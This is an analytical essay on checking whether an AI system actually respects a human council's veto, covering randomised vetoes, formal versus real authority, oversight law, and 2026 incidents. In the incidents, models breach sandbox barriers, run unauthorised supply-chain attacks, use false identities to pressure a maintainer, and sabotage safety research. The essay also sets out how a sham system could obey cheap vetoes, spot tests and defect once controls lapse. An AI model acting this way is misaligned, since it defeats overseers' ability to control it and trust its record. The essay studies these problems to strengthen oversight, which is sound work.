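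Random vetoes stop projects that the council considers good. In the example, vetoing 100 proposals would leave people without 55 results they would otherwise have had after a year. Vetoing 20 would reduce the expected loss to 11, but if the proportions stayed the same, the interval for the effect would widen to about 33 to 77 points, and the interval for the workaround rate to about 19% to 61%. A test of that size would be enough to show that vetoes make some difference, but not whether workarounds are unusual or routine.

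The council can reduce the harm further by limiting each random veto to two years and exempting urgent projects such as flood barriers. But a permanent exemption would let the system predict which projects will never be tested and give it a reason to describe projects as urgent, so someone else would have to decide which ones qualify. A two-year veto also tests only whether the system will wait.

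Time is another limit. At forty proposals a year, the council would need five years to collect 200. The system could improve a lot in that time, so the result would be an average over versions that no longer exist.

### Could an agreement include such tests?

The council can reasonably decide whether to veto a project by drawing lots when its members are evenly split, as some electoral laws do for tied elections. A system might object that it promised to respect the council's judgement, not a random draw, but the council could answer that a veto binds whatever the reasons for it. That answer fails when every member supports the project, because the draw could then overrule the people whose right it is meant to protect.

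Residents have a stronger complaint. The village that loses its new clinic is made worse off by a check that benefits everyone, and nobody could give the villagers a reason that concerned their clinic. Reeves's account still supports some form of test, because it holds that people are entitled to reasonable means of checking that others respect their rights. The agreement could compensate the villagers, or let regions choose whether to enter the draw in return for a payment. Regions that volunteer might differ from the others, in which case the result would apply only to places like them.

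Random vetoes could also encourage the conduct they are meant to detect. If any project might be vetoed at random, a careful planner would have an innocent reason to prepare a backup for each important one. The agreement could require the system to declare every backup when it submits a project. An undeclared backup would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could look for it directly.

A less intrusive method is to vary who decides, as India did, and leave every decision to people's own judgement. The council could split into two panels and assign each proposal to one of them by lot, after the system has submitted it. Suppose one panel vetoes 10% of its proposals and the other 30%. If the system gets its result in 89.5% of the first panel's cases and 78.5% of the second's, the effect of a veto is

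(89.5 − 78.5) / (30 − 10) = 0.55

or 55 points, the same as in the coin-toss example. Every veto here expresses a real objection, so no good project is lost to chance and there are no test vetoes for the system to recognise. The estimate applies to the projects on which the panels would disagree. It also assumes that the panels affect results only through their vetoes. If the stricter panel also persuaded the system to change its designs, the calculation would credit those changes to the vetoes.

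The main difficulty is getting enough cases. The panels disagree on only about a fifth of the proposals, so the council would need roughly 3,000 proposals to match the precision of the coin-toss test, which would take about 75 years at forty a year. The panels could finish much sooner if they also reviewed thousands of small projects, but most of the evidence would then concern projects the system could easily do without.

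Neither method measures the veto's influence on projects that the system never submits because it expects a veto. Measuring that would require removing the veto at random, for example by exempting randomly chosen regions from review and comparing what the system proposed there with what it proposed elsewhere. People in the exempt regions would lose their protection during the test, and a port built in that time would remain after the veto was restored.

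## Whether approval counts when the holder cannot judge the proposal

If the council can't tell which projects to veto, an AI system could stop work after every veto and still achieve nearly all its goals. The counterfactual test would miss this problem because it measures what happens after a veto, regardless of whether the veto was informed or random.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) observe that top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose, although they have the right to refuse. Their model explains when someone with formal authority will let a subordinate decide.

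### When it is reasonable to approve without understanding

The model has a principal, here the council, which holds formal authority, and an agent, here the AI system, which recommends projects. All the projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither side would choose a project blindly. With some effort, the council has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the system has probability e.

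If the council is informed, it picks the project it likes best, which is worth B to it. If it is uninformed, it follows the system's recommendation. The system recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to the council on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the council can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose E is 0.05 and e is 0.99. The council truly decides in 5% of cases. In another 94% (0.95 × 0.99), it approves whatever the system chose, and in the remaining 1% neither side knows enough to choose. The council in our example is weaker still, since it can refuse a project but can't substitute one it prefers.

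The table compares this policy with vetoing every project the council does not understand.

| Agreement of interests (α) | Council approves when uninformed | Council vetoes when uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94B | 0.05B |
| 0.5 | 0.52B | 0.05B |
| 0.2 | 0.24B | 0.05B |
| −1.1 | −0.98B | 0.05B |

At an α of 0.95, approving blindly is sensible, as following a good surgeon's advice may be for a patient. At 0.2, approving blindly is still better than refusing, but the council gets about a quarter of what it could have had if it understood its options. Reasonable members would approve in both cases, so their approval doesn't show that the projects serve them well.

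The last row goes beyond the model, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's preferred project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Suppose instead that nine projects in ten are worth B to the council and the tenth does 20B of damage. The average project is then worth 0.9B − 2B, or −1.1B, so the council should veto any project it does not understand.

The council could try to estimate α from how earlier projects turned out, since people can often see the effects of a dam they could not have assessed in advance. But rare disasters are easy to miss. If one project in ten were disastrous, the chance of forty good results in a row would be only 1.5%. If one in 100 were disastrous, the chance would be 67%, and a large enough disaster could still outweigh all the benefits.

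The model also shows how little the right to overrule may be worth. Aghion and Tirole point out that formal authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed. If E and e stay fixed, having the final say adds

E × e × (1 − α) × B

to the council's expected benefit. This is about 0.0025B when α is 0.95 and 0.04B when α is 0.2. With a trustworthy system the veto is almost redundant. With an untrustworthy one it would be valuable, but the council knows enough to use it in only about one case in twenty.

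### Why the council may stay uninformed

The council could try harder to understand the projects, but it has less reason to as it comes to trust the system. In the model, the benefit of a small increase in E is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.99, this expression is about 0.06B if α is 0.95 and 0.80B if α is 0.2. A council that wrongly believed α to be 0.95 would therefore see little point in the investigations that could correct its mistake.

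The system may have a reason to keep the council uninformed. Let β be the share of its best possible result that the system gets, on average, when the council chooses. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains from making the principal's investigation easier only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.99, even a system with a β of 0.95 would do better by withholding information. This assumes that the system cares only about its own benefit, and one that wanted the council to understand would behave differently. The drafters would be unwise to rely on that, and could instead require the system to hand over specific data.

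Lack of time has a similar effect. Forty projects a year leave about nine days for each if the council takes them one at a time. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal is more likely to rubber-stamp an urgent proposal, because each day of checking reduces the benefit. They also suggest that an agent whose project the principal would dislike might submit it late to avoid scrutiny, in which case lateness would be a reason to check more closely.

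An uninformed council can still use its veto to demand proof. In a variant of the model, one project would harm the principal, and the agent has evidence that she can easily check. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. The council could likewise veto every dam unless independent engineers confirm that it would survive a given flood. This protects people only from harms they have thought to name, and only if the engineers can understand the evidence.

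### Four conditions for effective oversight

Aghion and Tirole's principal lacks only information. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a longer list of what a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
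- Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role requires.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. Someone who does not meet them may take the blame for harm she could not have prevented. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to act.

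The evidence in the previous sections mostly concerns causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option", and a veto that the system ignores is one too. The table applies the four conditions to the council.

| Condition | What a veto log can show | What a causal test can show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether work stopped after each veto | How much a veto changes the result | Inspections for workarounds |
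| Epistemic access | What members received, and when | Nothing, if a draw decides | Tests of whether members notice faults |
| Self-control | Hours worked and the size of the backlog | Nothing, if a draw decides | Signs of exhaustion, threats or manipulation |
| Fitting intentions | Votes by members with a known interest | Nothing, if a draw decides | Members' income, career prospects and other loyalties |

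Random draws reveal nothing about the last three conditions because they take the decision out of the members' hands. Assigning proposals to two panels at random would reveal a little more, but if both panels almost always voted the same way, this would not show whether they were equally well informed or equally dependent on the system's advice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

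The conditions can also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the participants knew less. But council members who believe their veto has no effect may well stop reading the proposals, and would then be unprepared to use the veto if it began to work.

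The rules for recording decisions can push members towards approval. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a machine may let a bad result stand because they doubt they could justify the override. If the council must give written reasons only for vetoes, approving is easier. Requiring reasons for approvals too would remove that bias, though tired members might copy their reasons from the system's summary.

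Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This measure would show when a council of diligent experts had prevented no harm, but like other outcome measures, it leaves the cause of any improvement uncertain.

### Evidence from people who review machines

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied American child-welfare workers who answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, such as families' past contact with child-welfare services. The workers took the scores into account but did not follow them automatically. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, they sent some cases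 for investigation even when the displayed score was low.

The workers had two advantages that the council may lack. They could look up the correct family history in another part of the data system, and they already knew how to do the job without the score. Their performance shows that people can correct a flawed machine when they have independent information and the freedom to disagree. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers can correct a system that understands the task far better than they do and supplies most of their information.

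Reviewers also need enough time. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. Anyone who checked all 82 answers had under 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, but some chose the tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The workshops were small and aimed to improve software design, so they don't provide a reliable rate of missed errors.

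In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call reported similar haste in decisions about whom to kill. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that during the war in Gaza an AI system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and that they spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine targets independently. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a decision that someone else had already examined carefully. But if the officers' account is accurate, nobody had done that, and the officers had the authority to refuse a target but too little time to find a reason to.

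### Neglect or better supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people, though the decisions are usually less serious. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI programming tool that can edit files and run commands. By default, the user must approve each action, but she can turn on automatic approval instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

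This looks like neglect, and other evidence supports that reading. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on published research and 14 expert interviews and concluded that operators review an AI agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and may gradually hand over decisions they never intended to give up. Among its business customers, Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on complex ones.

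However, experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often. New users stopped it in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), while experienced users stopped it in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervised the tool, from approving every step to letting it work and intervening when something went wrong. A manager who stops reading every email her staff send, but steps in when a negotiation goes badly, may be supervising them better than before.

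The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it seems. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one when the tool asks, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore be making the same objections later. The averages also don't show whether the people who switched off approval are the ones who interrupt. Not every interruption is an objection, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

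We would need to know how many serious mistakes the users caught to choose between the two readings. Suppose Claude Code makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 turns, and users interrupt 90 of the turns. Those interruptions might catch 45 of the mistakes or only five, and the interruption rate would be 9% either way. The figures come from the company that sells the tool, which used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

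Similarly, if the council stopped examining small bridges one by one, it might have freed its engineers to study the dams properly, or it might have stopped paying attention. An auditor could find out by checking whether the council was spending more time on each dam and finding more of the faults.

### What European law requires of human reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Under 2018 guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant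 data.

A company might still argue that a person made the final decision because an employee signed it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but the court considered who had real authority, which could be whoever produced the score.

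Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
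- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements have been postponed along with the Act's record-keeping duty.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two articles by what happens if the person does nothing. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as allowing no decision without a human contribution, and Baum and Laux compare this requirement to a gate. They compare oversight under Article 14 to a switch, because the system proceeds unless someone intervenes. The council's 30-day veto is a switch, so the system may build the dam if the members don't object because they are ill, overworked or confused.

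Replacing the veto with an approval requirement would make the council's failures safer, because a project it had not managed to assess would wait. This is better if a bad project could do enormous damage, as in the last row of the α table. But it would also delay useful projects, and a growing backlog might lead members to sign without assessing them. Baum and Laux class a mandatory signature as a gate even if signing has become routine, so the presence of a gate is not evidence that members are judging the projects.

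Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control reasonably well but has little on fitting intentions. It also omits the system's inputs, although the child-welfare workers caught errors partly because they could see the correct input data. A more basic problem is that Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do. She could have excellent training and a working stop button and never read a case, so a regulator would need evidence of what she did.

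### Signs that the council is using its own judgement

It is a useful sign if council members record their decision before they see the system's recommendation. People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the facts that support it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the answer only after they have made up their own minds. The council needs the plan to judge a dam, but the system could submit the plan and survey data first and its case for approval a week later.

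Suppose members would have vetoed 12 of the year's 40 projects on the data alone, but vetoed only one after reading the system's case. They might have changed their minds about the other 11 because the explanations were good or because they simply deferred to the system. An auditor could ask each member which fact changed her view, then have outside engineers check whether it was true and relevant. If members cited the system's confidence instead of any fact about the dam, that would be evidence of deference.

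Auditors should also examine a random sample of approvals, because an audit of vetoes alone would miss most of the council's decisions. They could ask members to explain, without the system's help, what they expected a port to do to the fishing coast and what finding would have made them refuse it. Auditors could then compare the members' predictions with what happened. Members who can't name anything that would have made them veto the project probably didn't assess it, even if it turns out well.

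Planting errors is a more direct test. Some airport scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether staff notice them. Similarly, independent engineers could plant serious faults in some proposals and correct them before construction. The council would also have to review sound proposals, since it could catch every planted fault by vetoing everything.

Suppose the council vetoes 14 of 20 proposals with planted faults and three of 20 sound ones. If an informed council always decides correctly, and an uninformed one vetoes both kinds equally often, the difference between the two rates is an estimate of E:

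14/20 − 3/20 = 0.55

The council would then understand about 55% of such proposals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%. A council that vetoed three of each kind would have an estimated E of zero, even if the AI system had obeyed every veto.

The estimate applies only to faults like the ones the engineers planted. If they hid an arithmetic error in the flood calculations, a good result would show that the council can find arithmetic errors. A far more capable system could propose a dam with a drawback that no engineer would think to plant, and the council might approve it after passing every test. Other AI systems could help design harder faults and advise the council on real proposals. But the council would then need evidence that these advisers don't share the first system's blind spots or interests, and it may be no better at judging their advice than at judging the original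 plan.

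## Whether conduct under observation predicts conduct when the stakes are high

Council members may behave differently when they know that auditors are reading the veto log and testing them. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, measured the effect of being watched on delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, during the 2010 session in which it rejected the high-speed railway. Working with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, they chose 144 delegates at random and kept 318 others as a control group. The newspaper gave each chosen delegate a web page with transcripts and a scorecard, updated daily, that counted speeches, questions to ministers and critical questions. Over 800,000 visitors opened these pages.

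Delegates could comment on bills in debates, which rarely embarrassed anyone. They could also question ministers directly in query sessions, and one minister had resigned after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal. If publicity worked as its supporters hoped, the delegates chosen for it should have asked more questions and more critical ones.

On average, publicity made no detectable difference. But delegates' exposure varied, because few people in the poorer provinces had internet access. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, the estimates imply that publicity led a delegate to ask one fewer question and cut the share of critical questions by about 12 percentage points. The effects were smaller when Malesky and colleagues used the average of all earlier sessions as the baseline instead of the previous session alone. Delegates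 with high exposure also made more speeches in the harmless debates, so they seem to have shifted their effort to where it was visible and safe.

The chosen delegates were about 10% less likely than the others to keep their seats in the 2011 election, mainly because officials did not renominate them. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters were responsible. They suggest that leaders can accept criticism in a closed forum but fear it when the public is listening.

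Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, reads the same results as a net benefit of transparency. In the fullest version of the original model, the effect of publicity on the number of questions is

0.271 − 0.179 × (internet subscriptions per 100 people)

which is negative only above about 1.5 subscriptions. More than 80% of delegates worked in places where, according to Anderson, the model predicts a positive effect, though one that chance could explain. He also points out that the two groups of delegates differed before the experiment began. And because nobody assigned internet access at random, delegates from the big cities may have reacted differently for some other reason. The experiment is good evidence that publicity does not always make representatives bolder, and weaker evidence that it silences them.

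In Vietnam, the people being observed were those with the right to ask questions, and the leaders they questioned could influence their careers. The council could have the same problem if the AI system, or politicians who liked its projects, could affect who was reappointed. If an auditor published every member's objections, members might object less and make harmless comments more often. The council would then look contented to the auditor, partly because of the scorecard she published.

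### Why a sham party obeys cheap vetoes

Observation can also change the conduct of the bound party, and here the likely effect is that it behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose the AI system plans to ignore the council one day over a project worth 100 to it. It can do so only if people still trust it enough by then to have relaxed their controls, and it puts the chance of this at 60%. Its good reputation is therefore worth 60. If the council vetoes a project worth g today, and defiance would destroy that reputation, the system obeys as long as

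g < 0.6 × 100

A system that sincerely means to keep the agreement and one that only pretends to will behave differently only when a veto would make the system lose more than 60, and the council may never have cast such a veto. A system that has obeyed so far might be waiting for the council's leverage to fade, or for people to reward its good record by exempting some projects from review.

In the earlier Bayesian example, the port that the system gave up raised the observer's confidence from 39% to 86%, because she gave a sham system only a 0.03 probability of doing this. If she raises that probability to 0.20, her confidence becomes

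(0.39 × 0.3) / (0.39 × 0.3 + 0.61 × 0.20) ≈ 0.49

or 49%. The more capable the system is, the more plausible it is that a sham would plan ahead in this way.

### What 300 obeyed vetoes would establish

After 300 vetoes, all obeyed, the council can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%, provided that breaches fall at random. The calculation is the same as for the audits of skipped steps, and the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of vetoes.

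The bound applies only to vetoes like those 300. Suppose 285 of them concerned minor projects and 15 major ones. The bound for major projects, based on only 15 cases, is then about 18%. If none of the 300 concerned a project central to the system's plans, the council can't use the record to bound how often the system would ignore a veto of that kind. At ten vetoes a year, collecting 300 would take 30 years, far longer than any one version of the system is likely to last.

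### AI systems that went beyond their limits

Present AI systems offer some direct evidence, because companies and governments now give them limits and record what they do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. In one internal test, the model was instructed to post its results only to a company messaging service. The model instead followed the exercise's public rules for participants, which were to post on an open website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to block outside access.

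Earlier models gave up at that point. Anyone inspecting their records would have found that they stayed inside the barrier, but they did so because they were less persistent. A clean record can reflect a lack of ability or determination, in which case it is little help in predicting how a more capable successor will behave.

OpenAI paused access to the model because the company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.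 The limits held by the company's own account, but that account covers only a short period of close monitoring.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported less reassuring results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of a simulated security test in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real system was at risk.

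Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A log of these runs would contain a request followed by an answer, although no person had decided anything. The council's agreement has a similar weakness, because it lets the system build after 30 days of silence.

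Clearer rules seem to have helped, which fits the earlier argument for terms that leave little room for interpretation. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally went beyond those parts, in two of 500 runs according to MindStudio, a software company.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. The company gave up a release it presumably wanted, so its internal checks had some effect. Outsiders can't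 tell from this how many failures those checks missed.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on general release in November. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it and GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were told to attack this network, so the result shows nothing about obedience. But AISI had expected the test to last months, and a model beat it at the first attempt. A record of good conduct can go out of date just as quickly if the next model can do things its predecessor could not.

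### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra respects limits better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures for authorised targets. OpenAI also compared the two models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
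|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misconduct in simulated programming tasks (OpenAI) | The baseline | About half as many |
| Completed an attack outside the scope of the test (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Ability may explain part of the difference. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so a more capable model can score higher even if it is no more willing to attack. The results would have looked much the same if both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Astra finishing nearly all of its attempts and Sol only a fifth. But Astra also asked for permission more often, and AISI found that it carried out a wider range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, so the two models probably differ in more than skill.

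The tests also covered different situations, and a model may have learned to respect the kinds of limit its developer trains and tests. Either way, someone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have predicted the wrong ranking in AISI's simulation. A test of minor bridges could differ from a veto of the system's most valuable project much more than these two tests differed from each other.

Other tests have found few or no breaches. Nexairi Mentis, summarising an April 2026 AISI study, reports that four models had no confirmed cases of sabotaging safety research and could not reliably tell the test from real use. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a further test, in which models had to continue work they had not begun. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview committed sabotage in 7% of cases and the other models in 0–4%. In most of the Mythos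 Preview cases, its written reasoning did not match what it did.

### Does awareness of testing make conduct better or worse?

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that one model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single training run. Researchers can count only the awareness they detect, so such figures may be too low. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of evaluation limits what it can conclude from its tests of Astra, and AISI calls this problem the main limitation of its own results.

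People usually worry that tests make a model look safer than it is. But a model may also behave less carefully in a test because it believes that nothing there is real, and this seems to have happened several times in 2026. Anthropic investigated four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

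In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the likely explanation but later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

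Two other models behaved differently from Mythos 5. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real, although it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so making the limit clear changed its behaviour. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse for finishing the task.

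AISI had its own incident in July 2026, when it ran two security challenges 122 times with live internet access. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it created false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The limits on the agents were partly unclear because, as OpenAI notes, nobody had told them exactly how they could use the internet. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

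Real breach rates could be higher or lower than test results. AISI's 29.2% for Astra would be too low if the model held back because it suspected a test, and too high if it attacked only because it thought the targets were imaginary. The second possibility should not reassure the council, because a system that ignores a real veto after mistaking it for an exercise will still flood the valley.

### Detected breaches and disguised ones

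These incidents can be read as encouraging, because people learned of the breaches, often in detail, and changed the systems afterwards. OpenAI's long-running model wrote in its comments to the user that it was getting around a security scanner. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond its assigned task. If an AI system ignored a veto this openly, the council would soon know.

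Several details support the other reading, that people find the breaches nobody has tried to hide. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set containing the fourth incident, which was discovered only when the company was collecting material for an outside investigator. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, but the company used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

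The false identities in AISI's incident were meant to deceive the maintainer, not the people running the test, but a system that can deceive one overseer may be able to deceive another.

Both readings predict the breaches found so far. They differ on how many remain undetected, and counting more of the obvious ones will not settle that. Planting disguised breaches and measuring what share the inspectors find would be more useful, though this has the same limit as planting faults in proposals to test the council.

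The incidents are also weak evidence about systems that plan to defect later, since such a system would have produced no incident. In each of Anthropic's cases, the model was pursuing the exercise it had been given, and the company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The evidence from 2026 is therefore mostly about whether limits hold when a system is determined to finish a task. That matters to the council, because the same determination could lead a system to build a dam that had been vetoed, but long-term deceit is a different danger.

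### Tests that the system cannot recognise

Unannounced tests help only if they look like ordinary business. Suppose a sham system obeys every veto it classifies as a test and ignores half of the others. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of genuine vetoes for tests, inspectors will see it ignore 5% of test vetoes, while it ignores 45% of genuine ones. If it can't tell them apart and classifies half of each kind as tests, it ignores 25% of both. Inspectors would then learn the true rate, and the system would also ignore fewer genuine vetoes because it couldn't tell which were tests.

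Besides making test vetoes binding, the council could avoid telling its staff which cases the inspectors are studying. It should also be wary of telling the system that some vetoes are only exercises. The Claude models' instructions described their situation as a simulation, which gave them a reason to discount evidence that it was real.

The length of a test matters as well as its secrecy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored work. Long tasks are hard to reproduce in a day. The council could instead permit the system to build in one region first and then in several, with inspections throughout and the power to withdraw permission.

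### Vetoes of rising value

Raising the stakes gradually can expose a system that would obey only up to a point. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that the system is sincere. If it is a sham, she thinks that the value at which it would start to defy the council is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A veto of a project worth 40, if the system obeys it, rules out 40% of the possible shams, and her confidence becomes

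0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Another dozen obeyed vetoes of projects worth 40 would leave it there, because any sham that obeyed the first would obey the rest. One obeyed veto of a project worth 80 would raise it to about 83%.

The council should therefore prefer vetoing a few projects that are worth a lot to the system over vetoing many that are worth little, provided that it can establish what they are worth. It would need good reasons for each veto, or it would be giving up valuable projects just to learn something. It would also need to keep enough leverage to survive a failed test. If the system defies a veto of a project worth 80 while the council can still halt construction, people lose a dam site but learn something vital, that the system will defy a veto when the stakes are high. If they first learn this from a project worth 100, after they have given up their controls,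 they can't act on it.

A system that would defect only when it could do so permanently will pass every test that leaves the council able to respond. Passing a series of such tests therefore doesn't show how the system will act once the council can no longer respond.

### Readers from outside

Outside investigators can check conclusions that a company has an interest in reaching. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate its four incidents. METR will have access to records from before and after the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This is much wider access than a regulator would have with only the company's summary, but Anthropic still holds the records, and the first agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

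Two groups of readers working separately can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one group finds 20 breaches in the council's records and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. If each breach is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

and since the groups found 23 different breaches between them, about two remain. The assumption fails for breaches that the system has disguised well. If there were ten more that neither group could recognise, the two lists would be exactly the same and the estimate would still be 25. The method works better if the groups rely on different evidence, for example if one reads the system's reasoning and the other inspects building sites without seeing it.

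Outside inspectors may also avoid the harm that publicity seems to have done in Hanoi. Inspectors with no influence over council members' careers could read every question and draft objection in confidence, and the council could publish both after the decision. Malesky and colleagues note that most countries already withhold the working papers behind a decision until officials have carried it out, so that advisers can speak frankly. The public would have to trust the inspectors until the council published the records.

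### Evidence from inside the model

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI system's decision, whereas they can only observe what a government did. Anthropic's researchers returned Claude to a chosen point in an episode, changed what it could see, and recorded what it did next. Inspectors could test the veto in the same way. They would restore the system to the moment before the council's decision on the dam, then give it an approval in 100 reruns and a veto in another 100. The reruns would not affect any real dam, so the test could cover projects far too important to veto at random.

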